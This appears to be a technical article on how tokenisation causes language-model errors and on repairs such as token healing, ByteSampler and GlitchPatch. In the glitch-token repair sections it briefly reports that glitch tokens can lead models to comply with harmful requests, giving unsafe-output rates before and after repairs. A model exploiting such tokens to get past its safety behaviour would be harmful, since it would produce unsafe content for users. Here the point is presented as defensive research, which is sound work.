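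Models still struggle with ciphers when every character has to be right. R1 and GPT-5 both averaged a similarity of 0.96 to the correct text, so most of their answers were close. Small errors add up over a long text, as carrying errors do in long addition, so these failures may not come from tokenisation.

Aligned tables test whether a model can control the characters it writes, because it has to account for the width of its own tokens to add the right number of spaces. R1 did worse than V3 on this task, even though it used 36 times as many tokens, so a model that breaks down a prompt into characters can't necessarily control the characters in its output.

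These comparisons can't isolate the effect of RLVR, because the models in each pair differ in other training, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 are more than two years apart. OpenAI's o4-mini gives cleaner evidence about reasoning length, because Hou and colleagues tested the same model at two settings. Its score on the diagonal Gomoku task rose from 42% at the low setting to 97% at the high one, while its average token count across the Gomoku tasks rose from 2,069 to 13,037. The extra reasoning clearly helped, whatever training taught the model to use it. The newest model in the test dates from August 2025, so current models may do better on the remaining tasks.

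Longer reasoning helped smaller models less reliably. The researchers tested two versions of Qwen2.5 that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's answers, using supervised training rather than reinforcement learning. On Sokoban maps, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 69%, compared with 37% for the ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same size, but the 7-billion-parameter version scored only 11%, compared with 29% for the ordinary model. When the researchers controlled the length of the smaller version's reasoning about biological sequences, its answers improved up to about 2,048 tokens and then got worse.

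## How do the errors appear in generated text?

Step-by-step reasoning can make the letters inside a token explicit, but it can't prevent an error in the first token the model writes. Such an error is typical of the partial token problem, in which a prompt ends in the middle of what would normally be one token. The model may then continue the text badly even when it has all the information it needs.

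### Why the right continuation becomes improbable

*Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (Phan, Amos and colleagues, 2025) uses an artificial language with only two letters, A and B, to explain the problem. After an A, the next letter is A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. The vocabulary has three tokens: A, B and AA. The tokeniser works from left to right and always takes the longest token that fits, so AABABAA becomes AA, B, A, B, AA.

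The tokeniser uses the single token A only when the next letter is B, because it would otherwise use the token AA. A model trained on this text therefore learns that B always follows the token A. If a user types a single A and asks for the next letter, the model predicts B with certainty, although the true chance of another A is 60%.

The model has learned the training data correctly. The error arises because the tokeniser treats the end of the prompt as the end of a token, when it is only where the user stopped typing.

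*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OLMo2-1B. The model's tokeniser splits the prompt "Hello wor" into "Hello" and " wor". The model then gives "ld" a probability of only 0.0005, because " world" is a single token in its training data. When the prompt is just "Hello", the model gives " world" a probability of 0.03, about 60 times higher, even though that prompt contains none of the word.

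Training on varied splits reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Suppose half the training texts use the token AA and half use only single letters. Take 100 places in each half where an A follows a B. The single-letter texts have the token A at all 100 places, and another A follows at 60 of them. The other texts have AA at 60 places and the token A at only 40, where B always follows. Across both halves, another A follows the token A in 60 of 140 cases, or 43%. Phan and colleagues trained a small model on such a mixture, and it predicted 43%, well below the true rate of 60%.

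### Prompts that end after a complete word

In English, users can mostly avoid the problem by ending a prompt after a complete word, without a space. *Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies text where this doesn't work. Chinese has no spaces between words, so one token can cover the end of one word and the start of the next. German joins words into compounds such as "Eigelb" (egg yolk), made of "Ei" and "gelb", which a tokeniser may split into "E", "igel" and "b". In code, a tokeniser often merges several punctuation marks into one token.

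Across seven tokenisers, 14% to 25% of word boundaries in Chinese Wikipedia fell inside a token. The range for German was 3% to 38%. In code, every tokeniser except Gemma's put at least half of the boundaries after punctuation marks inside a token.

To measure the effect, Xu and colleagues gave models a sentence or a piece of code and asked for an exact copy. The prompt also included the beginning of the copy, which ended at a natural boundary inside a token. For comparison, they shortened this partial copy to the previous token boundary. Both prompts contained the full text, so the task required no outside knowledge or guessing.

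The table shows how often the model continued correctly. The last column converts the average difference in log-probability into a factor, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Text | Copy stops between tokens | Copy stops inside a token | Correct token less probable by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | Chinese | 93.9% | 15.4% | 1,800 |
| Qwen3 32B | German | 89.5% | 16.4% | 740 |
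| Qwen3 32B | Code | 88.5% | 5.1% | 1,900 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | German | 88.4% | 27.1% | 65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Code | 99.2% | 5.2% | 930 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Code | 99.6% | 4.0% | 10 |

The paper summarises the drop in probability as three orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1,000. This fits the Chinese results and most of the code results. In German, the factor ranges from about 40 to 740, so the summary overstates the drop there. Accuracy fell by at least 61 percentage points in every case.

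Some of the wrong continuations were harmless, such as a different Chinese word with the same meaning. Others added a space or skipped a character, which can break a program. Accuracy also fell by 31 to 71 points when the models translated sentences or wrote code from descriptions, tasks in which several continuations can be correct.

In model families with several sizes, the drop was as large or larger in the bigger models. Xu and colleagues suggest that bigger models have learned more thoroughly how the tokeniser splits text. After "process" and "in", a bigger model would give "g" a lower probability, because the tokeniser would have used the single token "processing". They haven't tested this explanation, but it would account for the contrast with typos, which larger models handle better.

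Chat products mostly avoid the problem because special tokens separate the user's message from the reply. The problem matters more in code editors, where people often pause in the middle of a name, and in software that writes the start of an answer for the model to finish.

### Going back one token

A simple remedy, called token healing, removes the last token of the prompt and requires the model's new text to begin with the removed characters. If the prompt is "Hello wor", token healing removes " wor", and the model can then choose " world".

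Token healing can fail when the correct continuation has a token boundary inside the text that was removed. In a toy vocabulary used by Phan and colleagues, "yummy" becomes "yum" and "my". Token healing removes "my" and allows only the two tokens that begin with it, "my" and "myu". But the longer text "yummyum" becomes "yum", "m" and "yum", and token healing excludes this sequence because "m" is shorter than the removed "my".

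Token healing can also replace an unusual word with a common one. One test program contained a variable misspelled "delimeter", and the prompt stopped after "delim". Without any remedy, the model completed the name as "delimter". With token healing, it wrote "delimiter", which is the usual spelling and a single token, but no variable in the program had that name.

Going back further doesn't reliably help. Hayase and colleagues had OLMo2-1B predict the next character at random points in English documents. Going back one token raised accuracy from 29.5% to 71.6%, and going back two raised it to 76.3%, but going back four gave only 75.4%. They think the model often splits the rewritten part of the prompt in an unusual way, which makes its prediction less accurate.

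### Adding up the possible token sequences

An exact solution considers every canonical token sequence that could begin with the user's text. Phan and colleagues call these sequences the text's cover encodings. The last token of a cover encoding contains the end of the prompt and may extend beyond it. The probability that a text starts with the string x is the sum of their probabilities:

P(x) = Σ P(t), over all cover encodings t of x

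The probability of the next character c is then

P(c | x) = P(xc) / P(x)

In the two-letter language, let g be the probability that a text starts with A. The string "A" has two cover encodings, the token A with probability 0.4g and the token AA with probability 0.6g, which add up to g. The string "AA" has only one, the token AA, because the tokeniser never produces two separate A's. The chance that another A follows is therefore 0.6g / g, or 60%, which is correct. These probabilities come from the same trained model that predicted B with certainty.

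A long prompt can be split into tokens in too many ways to list, but most of these splits are not canonical. Once the method has fixed where the last token begins, the tokens before it must be the canonical encoding of the preceding text. The method therefore only has to try different starting points for the last token. Hayase and colleagues go further with their program, ByteSampler. They show that all the candidate splits share the same tokens except near the end of the prompt, so the model needs to process the shared part only once.

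For 100-character snippets, the model normally processes 23.5 tokens on average. ByteSampler adds 0.72 tokens. The method by Phan and colleagues adds 2.09 if the software reuses earlier calculations, and 49.5 if it doesn't. Listing all the splits would require about 2 × 10³⁰ tokens.

The software needs to do this only once per prompt. It picks one of the candidate sequences at random, in proportion to their probabilities, and then lets the model continue token by token as usual. It can also generate the whole answer byte by byte, but that takes more steps, and Phan and colleagues report that their version uses considerably more memory.

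Xu and colleagues compared the remedies on their copying task. These are the results for Qwen3 32B when the copy stops inside a token:

| Method | Chinese | German | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 15.4% | 16.4% | 5.1% |
| Token healing | 99.1% | 83.2% | 94.1% |
| ByteSampler | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The perfect scores show that the model could already do the task and that the token boundary caused the failures. Copying leaves little doubt about what comes next, so these scores don't show that ByteSampler always leads to the right text. Some of ByteSampler's developers also worked on this comparison. In the harder test of predicting the next character in English documents, ByteSampler reached 81.6%, ten points more than token healing. The gap was smaller for Chinese text with a small Qwen3 model, where ByteSampler scored 52.7% and token healing 49.2%.

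Phan and colleagues tested their exact method on filling gaps in Python programs with CodeLlama 7B. When the prompt ended directly with the unfinished code, the model solved 45.0% of the tasks at the first attempt. Token healing raised this to 62.7% and the exact method to 63.9%. With ten attempts, the figures were 66.5%, 83.8% and 84.3%. The paper's headline gain of 18% compares the exact method with no remedy, and token healing achieves nearly all of that gain.

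A different prompt format puts a special token between the unfinished code and the completion. With this format, the model solved 64.9% of problems at the first attempt without any remedy and 65.7% with the exact method. If a developer controls the format and the model supports such a token, this may be the easier solution.

The exact method still depends on an approximation. Non-canonical sequences never occur in the training data, so the method ignores the small probability that a trained model gives them.

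### Do models mistake a new split for a new word?

Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026), in *Say Anything but This*, argue that the existence of several token sequences for one text also causes failures in reasoning. They took news articles, put 5% of the words (not counting very common ones) in brackets, and asked models to replace only those words. The models came from four families and had between 270 million and 30 billion parameters. Over more than 11,000 trials, the researchers sorted the results into three groups:

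- "Replaced" means the model wrote a different word.
- "Unchanged" means it wrote the same word with the same tokens.
- "Different" means it wrote the same word with different tokens.

They call the last group phantom edits. In their view, the model changes the tokens and treats this as a successful replacement, although the reader sees the same word. Phantom edits occurred in every model family, and larger models did not consistently do better.

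The brackets may explain many of these cases more simply. In "[February]", the word follows a bracket, so the tokeniser uses the token without a leading space. If the model ignores the instruction and copies the word without its brackets, the word follows a space, and its normal token is " February". The token then changes even though the model has only copied the word. If the model copies the brackets too, the token can stay the same, and the result counts as "unchanged". The two groups may therefore differ mainly in whether the model kept the brackets.

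The results fit this explanation. In Gemma 3 4B, 72.2% of phantom edits replaced a single token with another, which Ayoobi and colleagues attribute largely to leading spaces. In about 20% of cases, the model used more tokens than the input, for example by writing "unbelievable" as "un", "bel" and "ievable". Brackets are a less likely cause of these splits. But a model can also split words this way when copying, so the splits aren't evidence that it attempted a replacement.

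Ayoobi and colleagues then blocked the output tokens that had produced phantom edits and repeated the test. Phantom edits fell to between 0% and 5% of trials, and most models also left fewer words unchanged. The researchers conclude that the models could already find a replacement, but that the alternative tokens had interfered.

This doesn't follow, because the blocked tokens spell the old word, so even a model that had ignored the instruction would have to write something else. A fair control would block the tokens of words in the "unchanged" group. If the models replaced those words just as often, the benefit would come from making copying harder, regardless of which tokens were blocked. The paper reports no such control.

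The design therefore doesn't separate tokenisation errors from weak instruction following. A better version would mark the words without changing the spaces around them and compare the model's tokens for each word with the canonical tokens for that word in its new position.

### Do errors grow as the text gets longer?

Models sometimes write a correct word with different tokens from those the tokeniser would choose (a non-canonical split), because nothing in the output step enforces the tokeniser's merge rules. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, measured how often this happens in German. Depending on the task, between 6% and 22% of Llama's outputs and between 5% and 29% of Qwen's contained at least one non-canonical split. Qwen2.5 7B produced the same translated sentence once with 26 tokens and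 once with 28, so users who pay by the token would pay different prices for the same text.

Longer outputs are more likely to contain such a split. If each token starts one with probability q, and the cases are independent, the chance of at least one in n tokens is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 0.1%, this is about 18% for 200 tokens and 63% for 1,000. Chatzi and colleagues also prove that a non-canonical sequence stays non-canonical whatever the model adds to it. This only means that one odd split makes the whole sequence non-canonical, and every later word can still have its normal tokens.

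A non-canonical split can persist when the word recurs. In longer German translations by GPT-4o mini, when a word first appeared with a non-canonical split, all its later occurrences had the same split in 88% of cases and all returned to the canonical form in 10%. The model seems to copy its own earlier tokens. Fine-tuning can also make non-canonical output persistent, and *FragToken* (2026) studies this as a way to make a model more expensive to run.

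An unusual split in the prompt may matter less as the answer gets longer. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the canonical tokens the model generates can help it recover, though the multilingual results show that it doesn't always do so.

A wrong word is more serious than an odd split, since it changes the text that the model continues from. In tests by Phan and colleagues, one program stopped at "is_palindr", partway through the name of a function that checks whether a number reads the same backwards. CodeLlama completed it as "is_palindrone". The rest of the program used "is_palindrome", so the model added a second function with that name, which called the first. This repaired the name, but the new function accepted only numbers of at least 10, while the task also counted single digits, so the program failed its tests.

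Phan and colleagues analysed only one prediction at a time and did not measure how such errors add up over hundreds of tokens. The example therefore shows that an early error can lead to others, but not how often this happens.

Smaller output units give a model more chances to make an error. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model converted to write bytes, so that each token became about four separate choices. When an early version always chose the most probable byte, 34 of its answers to 198 science questions reached the length limit without giving a result. The original model had no such failures. Choosing bytes at random according to their probabilities reduced the number to 24. The paper traces part of the problem to training examples that never ended with a scored stop signal, so the extra choices are not the only cause. ByteSampler avoids this risk because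 it leaves the model's weights unchanged and can return to normal tokens after the prompt.

### Allowing only canonical tokens

If non-canonical splits never occur in the training data, any probability a model gives them is wasted. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, propose "canonical" language models that give these splits a probability of zero. In the simplest version, the software checks each possible next token and removes those that would make the sequence non-canonical. If S is the set of tokens that remain, the new probability of a token t in S is

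new p(t) = p(t) / (sum of p over S)

With BPE, the check normally needs to compare the new token only with the one before it, so it is fast.

This step-by-step rule can push a model towards unlikely text. Suppose the model has generated "Hel" as the first part of "Hello", which has its own token. The rule forbids "lo", so the model must continue with a different word. A second version avoids this by applying the rule to complete texts, which is equivalent to generating many texts and discarding any with a non-canonical split. This preserves the relative probabilities of the remaining texts, but it is harder to carry out.

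The second version also shows how much probability the model gives to non-canonical texts. If Z is the total probability of all canonical texts, the second version makes each of them 1/Z times as probable, which lowers the loss by −log₂ Z bits per text. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average loss on a set of news sentences fell from 161.5 to 160.1 bits. Z is therefore about 2^−1.4, or 38%, which implies that about 60% of the texts this base model would generate without a prompt contain at least one non-canonical split. The loss still fell by less than 1%, because the probability given to non-canonical splits is spread over many tokens and is tiny at each step.

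Vieira and colleagues also fine-tuned two GPT-2 models with the rule built in, so that the models no longer had to learn it. On the news sentences, fine-tuning lowered the smaller model's loss from 201.4 to 143.7 bits without the rule and to 143.6 with it, so almost all of the gain came from fine-tuning. They suggest that training a model with the rule built in from the start might help more, but they haven't tried it.

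Better probabilities don't necessarily produce better answers. Chatzi and colleagues developed a similar method and tested it by returning to the token where an output had become non-canonical, then generating ten continuations with the method and ten without it. In German translation, spelling correction, rephrasing and mathematics, the scores with the method were the same or up to 0.02 lower on scales from 0 to 1. The model's own non-canonical splits therefore seem to do little harm to the text that follows. The method does ensure that identical texts cost the same, and it increases running time only slightly.

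Canonical generation also doesn't solve the partial token problem. If the rule covers the boundary between the prompt and the answer, it makes the problem worse, because the probability of "ld" after " wor" falls from 0.0005 to zero. The software would first have to revisit how the end of the prompt is tokenised, as ByteSampler does.

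## Which repairs work on a model that is already trained?

SFT and reinforcement learning do little for a token that hardly occurs in their training text, so researchers have also tried to repair glitch tokens directly. Of four published methods, GlitchPatch changes only the token IDs the model receives, GlitchEdit changes the token's embedding, GlitchProber corrects activations in the late layers, and GlitchCleaner adds a small trained component to those layers.

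### Repairs inside the network

The most obvious repair, fine-tuning the whole model on repeating its glitch tokens, can do a lot of damage. When Zhang and colleagues tried it on the chat version of Llama 2 7B with 3,000 questions and answers, the model's accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, fell from 45.3% to 22.9%, which is no better than guessing. The damage seems to depend heavily on the details of the fine-tuning. In *GlitchCleaner*, Fan, Li and Li (2026) fine-tuned the same model on its glitch tokens, and its MMLU score only fell from 46.4% to 42.3%.

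GlitchProber, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, leaves the weights alone. It first runs a sample of normal tokens through the model and notes which MLP neurons are active for more than 99% of them and which are active for none. When a prompt contains a glitch token, the software changes the activation a of these neurons:

a ← a + b, for neurons that are normally active

a ← a / c, for neurons that are normally inactive

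The values of b and c come from the average differences between glitch tokens and normal ones. In Llama 2, GlitchProber makes these changes in layers 19 to 28, because changing layers even closer to the output made the repair less effective. Across five models, it repaired between 38% and 63% of the glitch tokens. As a side effect, Llama 2's MMLU score fell to 41.7%.

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, introduced GlitchEdit, which changes embeddings without any training. The later GlitchPatch paper describes the edit as mixing the glitch token's embedding with those of 1 to 10 normal neighbours. A mixture of this kind has the form

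new e = (1 − s) e + s n

where e is the old embedding, n combines the neighbours' embeddings, and s is the neighbours' share, which the software varies in steps of 0.1. If no mixture passes the tests, the old embedding stays. In a model with tied embeddings, the edit also changes how likely the model is to write the token.

The GlitchEdit study focused mainly on safety, because glitch tokens can cause a model to comply with harmful requests. The edit reduced the average rate of unsafe outputs from 96.36% to 2.87%. This is good evidence that the edited models behave more safely, but it does not show that they process the tokens correctly, since a model can refuse a request without correctly interpreting every word in it.

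GlitchCleaner adds LoRA adapters to the MLPs in the late layers. If W is one of the original weight matrices, the model uses

W′ = W + λAB

A and B are small trained matrices that together add less than 0.1% to the number of parameters. The switch λ is 1 if the prompt contains a known glitch token and 0 otherwise, so a prompt without one goes through the original model. When the switch is on, the adapter affects the normal tokens in the prompt too.

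Fan and colleagues report that GlitchCleaner repaired 86.88% of glitch tokens on average across five models. However, they trained the adapter on the same tokens and prompt wording they used in the test, so the result may partly reflect memorised answers. For spelling and counting characters, they built separate training sets and repaired over 90% of the tokens in Llama 2. They didn't test whether training on one of these tasks helps the model use the token in other ways.

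### Why deleting a merge rule fails

Deleting the merge rule that produces an error-causing token makes the tokeniser leave the string in smaller pieces, which the model may handle better. However, when Tang and colleagues tried this before developing GlitchPatch, it created more glitch tokens than it removed.

In Qwen3.8-27B, for example, removing the merge that creates the token "rastructure" also stops the tokeniser from building the single token "Infrastructure", which the model handles well. The tokeniser then splits the word into three tokens, and the model fails the tests on that word.

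The table shows what happened when the researchers deleted the last merge of every glitch token. The counts are approximate because they were calculated from the published percentages.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Glitch tokens before | 22,000 | 29,500 |
| Glitch tokens repaired | 8,100 (36.8%) | 12,000 (40.7%) |
| Normal tokens broken | 10,300 (9.7%) | 14,200 (6.5%) |
| Glitch tokens after | 24,300 | 31,600 |

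Also deleting earlier merges splits the strings into smaller pieces, but this didn't reliably repair more glitch tokens. In Llama, the share of glitch tokens repaired went from 36.8% to 33.1% and then 37.8% as the researchers deleted further levels of merges. In Qwen, it rose to 44.2% and then fell to 38.6%. The number of broken normal tokens grew with every level in both models.

### How GlitchPatch finds a replacement

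GlitchPatch runs after the tokeniser has finished and doesn't change the merge rules. If "rastructure" is still a separate token at that point, GlitchPatch replaces its number with the numbers of other tokens that spell the same string. "Infrastructure" isn't affected, because by then it is a single token with a different number.

The software has to find a good replacement for each glitch token in advance. It considers every sequence of normal tokens that spells the string, including sequences that the merge rules would never produce. An 11-letter string such as "rastructure" can be cut in 10 places, so there are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 ways to split it. A split is a candidate only if all its pieces are in the vocabulary and pass the three glitch tests.

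Testing every candidate would take too long, so the software first ranks them with a cheaper score:

J = Σ f(v) + 0.5 Σ f(u, v) + 0.02d

Here f(v) is the share of three short prompts that the model fails when they contain the piece v, f(u, v) is the same share for two neighbouring pieces, and d is the number of tokens the replacement adds. A lower J is better. Suppose a candidate has two pieces, and the model fails no prompts with either piece alone but fails one of the three with the pair. The candidate's score is 0.5 × 1/3 + 0.02, or about 0.19. A candidate with three pieces and no failures scores 0.04, so it ranks higher even though it is longer.

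The eight best candidates go on to full tests. Each must let the model repeat the string, spell it and count its characters. The software then compares the survivors on 12 more prompts, which include spelling the string backwards and picking it from a list. Their score is

U = F/12 − 2R/m − 0.02d/8

F is the number of prompts the replacement fixes, R is the number it breaks, and m is the number the model passed with the original token. Suppose the model passed 4 of the 12 prompts with the glitch token, and a replacement that adds two tokens fixes 7 of the other 8. If it breaks none, U is 7/12 − 0.005, or 0.58. If it also breaks one of the four prompts the model had passed, U falls by 2/4 to 0.08, just above the required minimum of 0.05.

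The winner must then pass four new prompts. If it fails any of them, the software keeps the original token and doesn't try the runner-up, so these prompts don't affect which candidate wins. The software stores successful replacements in a table. When the model is in use, the software only has to look up each incoming token number in this table.

### The comparison on ten models

Tang and colleagues tested all four repairs on the full vocabularies of ten models. A glitch token counts as fixed only if the model passes all three tasks (repetition, spelling and counting) after the repair.

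| Repair | What it changes | Mean fix rate | Lowest and highest | Average preparation | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Activations | 24.63% | 12% and 36% | 2.2 hours | 9.2% |
| GlitchEdit | Embeddings | 58.39% | 51% and 66% | 4.3 hours | None |
| GlitchCleaner | Added adapter | 70.73% | 59% and 81% | 10.4 hours | 1.0% |
| GlitchPatch | Input token numbers | 85.10% | 81% and 91% | 0.9 hours | Under 0.1% |

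GlitchPatch had the highest fix rate on every model. But its developers ran the comparison, and their versions of the older methods did much worse than in the original papers, which report average fix rates of 50% for GlitchProber and 87% for GlitchCleaner.

The stricter definition of success is probably not the main reason for the gap. When Tang and colleagues counted only the repetition task, the averages were still 22.9% for GlitchProber and 68.3% for GlitchCleaner. The models and prompts also differed from those in the original studies, which could explain some of the gap.

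The researchers' versions of the older methods may also work differently from the originals. GlitchCleaner's adapter should stay off when a prompt contains no glitch token, so it shouldn't affect tests of normal tokens. Yet in the comparison, 713 normal tokens began to fail after the repair. Fan and colleagues also measured a much larger slowdown with a simple version of GlitchProber, from 66 to 12 tokens per second, than the 9.2% delay in the table. Only an independent comparison could establish how large GlitchPatch's lead is.

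GlitchPatch broke no normal tokens because, by design, its replacement table has no entries for them, so the model receives the same input as before. The other methods broke very few normal tokens, with average rates below 0.05%.

Much of GlitchPatch's success comes from searching for a separate replacement for each token. Tang and colleagues also tried fixed rules on three of the models, again replacing only the glitch tokens. Undoing the last merge fixed 38% to 44% of them, and splitting them into single characters or bytes fixed 48% to 54%, even with no limit on length. GlitchPatch fixed 85% to 89% in the same models. Splitting a glitch token into smaller pieces therefore does not always fix it, even when each piece is common.

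### Do the repairs help with real tasks?

GlitchPatch chooses its replacements with tests of repetition, spelling and counting, so a high fix rate on those tasks is partly expected. Tang and colleagues therefore tested it on three other tasks in five models, with 2,000 randomly chosen glitch tokens per model. The models had to answer questions about a named thing, copy a whole sentence, and complete a program that used the glitch token as a name.

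| Task | No repair | GlitchCleaner | GlitchPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a named thing | 43.7% | 58.4% | 69.3% |
| Copying a sentence | 39.5% | 53.8% | 65.7% |
| Completing a program | 52.6% | 61.3% | 68.3% |
| Average | 45.2% | 57.9% | 67.8% |

The gains are large, but nearly a third of the answers are still wrong, so the 85% fix rate overstates how reliable the tokens become. Some of these failures may be unrelated to tokenisation, because a model may know nothing about an obscure product however the software splits its name. Running the same tasks with ordinary names would show how much of the tokenisation problem remains, but the paper reports no such test.

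The replacement doesn't seem to disturb the surrounding text. In another test, the researchers asked about normal words in sentences that also contained a repaired token. Accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 percentage points in any of three models.

GlitchPatch makes no difference to most ordinary prompts. Across four standard benchmarks and ten models, 1.5% of questions contained a token that it replaces. Of those 489 cases, five answers changed from wrong to right and two from right to wrong. Replacements were most common in programming tasks, occurring in 6.2% of them. The repair therefore matters mainly to people who work with particular product names, database fields or pieces of code.

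GlitchPatch also reduced unsafe answers to harmful requests containing a glitch token. Across three models, the rate of unsafe answers was 23.4% without a repair, 8.8% with GlitchEdit and 6.1% with GlitchPatch. The paper doesn't give the rate for the same requests without glitch tokens, so it is unclear how many of the remaining unsafe answers the tokens caused.

### An error at one entry point

GlitchPatch adds no information to the model, so a replacement works only if the weights can already handle the text and the fault lies in the glitch token. With "fortawesome", for example, the model already had information about the icon library, but the single token didn't retrieve it.

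The repair avoids the error but leaves the glitch token's embedding and output vector unchanged. The model may still be unable to write that token, although it can pass the repetition test by spelling the string with other tokens.

Some tokens have no alternative spelling. In Qwen3.8-27B, this applies to 1,473 of the 29,451 glitch tokens, or 5%. They are mostly very short strings or single bytes, which the software can't divide into other suitable tokens. Another 7.5% have at least one alternative but remain unfixed. The more alternatives a token has, the better its chances:

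| Possible replacements | Glitch tokens | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,473 | 0% |
| 1 to 3 | 8,847 | 85.4% |
| 4 to 10 | 11,742 | 93.8% |
| 11 to 50 | 5,849 | 97.1% |
| More than 50 | 1,540 | 98.7% |

For tokens without an alternative, only a repair inside the network could help, unless the developer changes the text or the vocabulary.

The replacement table is specific to one tokeniser and one set of weights. Fine-tuning can change which pieces the model handles well, so the developer has to rebuild the table afterwards. This took between 0.4 and 2.1 hours on eight A100 GPUs, depending on the model. The repair also requires access to the token IDs, so someone who can only send text to a model can't apply it.

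### Choosing a better split for the task

Splitting the text differently can also help when none of the tokens is a glitch token. Zheng and colleagues tested this on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, without changing its weights. They chose four tasks in which they expected the normal split to hurt performance.

| Task | New split | Normal tokens | New split's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers | Groups of three from the right | 36.5% | 70.2% |
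| Describing what a program does | Single characters | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Counting a letter in a word | Single characters | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| Finding words whose initials spell an acronym | Single characters | 49.7% | 57.4% |

When digits are grouped from the right, every carry between groups happens at 1,000, however long the numbers are. In 8492079913 + 4877278482, one of the sums in the test, the last groups become "913" and "482". They add up to 1,395, so the model has to write 395 and carry 1.

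It is less clear why single characters help with programs. Each question asks the model to choose among four descriptions of a piece of code, so the model has to understand what the program does, not how its words are spelled. The gain of 14 points is very unlikely to be chance, because the test covered 4,800 questions in six programming languages. Zheng and colleagues suggest that single characters give the model more direct access to the written form of the code, but they don't test this.

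Splitting input into single characters is a poor choice for general use. It lowered the same model's accuracy on 19 of 20 standard benchmarks. On one of these, CUTE, which tests skills such as spelling and changing letters, the score fell from 68.0% to 52.7%. A split that helps with one letter task can therefore hurt on another, so a developer would have to test it on each kind of task.

Zheng and colleagues left the automatic search for the best split to later work. GlitchPatch does this search for individual glitch tokens, where the developer can check the result with simple tests. Finding the best split for a whole prompt is harder because it has far more possible splits and the correct answer is usually unknown.

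### Replacing the tokeniser or converting the model to bytes

A more radical repair is to replace the trained model's tokeniser. Deleting merge rules already changed the tokeniser slightly. Although it introduced no new tokens, the two models began to fail on 6% to 10% of the tokens they had previously handled well.

A new vocabulary is a much bigger change, because the model's embedding and output tables have no rows for its new tokens. The developer has to create these rows and train the model to use them. The new vocabulary can leave out fragments such as "rastructure", but any new token that is rare in the additional training text may again end up badly represented.

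Converting the model to bytes largely avoids this problem, because most of the 256 byte values are common in large, varied text datasets. The model also receives every letter and digit separately, so single tokens no longer hide the spelling of whole words.

The main drawback is that the same text takes several times as many tokens. The conversion also requires further training, which can introduce new errors. For example, an early version of the converted model in *One Byte, One Token* gave unfinished answers.

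ByteSampler needs no such training, but it changes only the tokens near the end of the prompt, so it wouldn't repair a glitch token earlier in the text.
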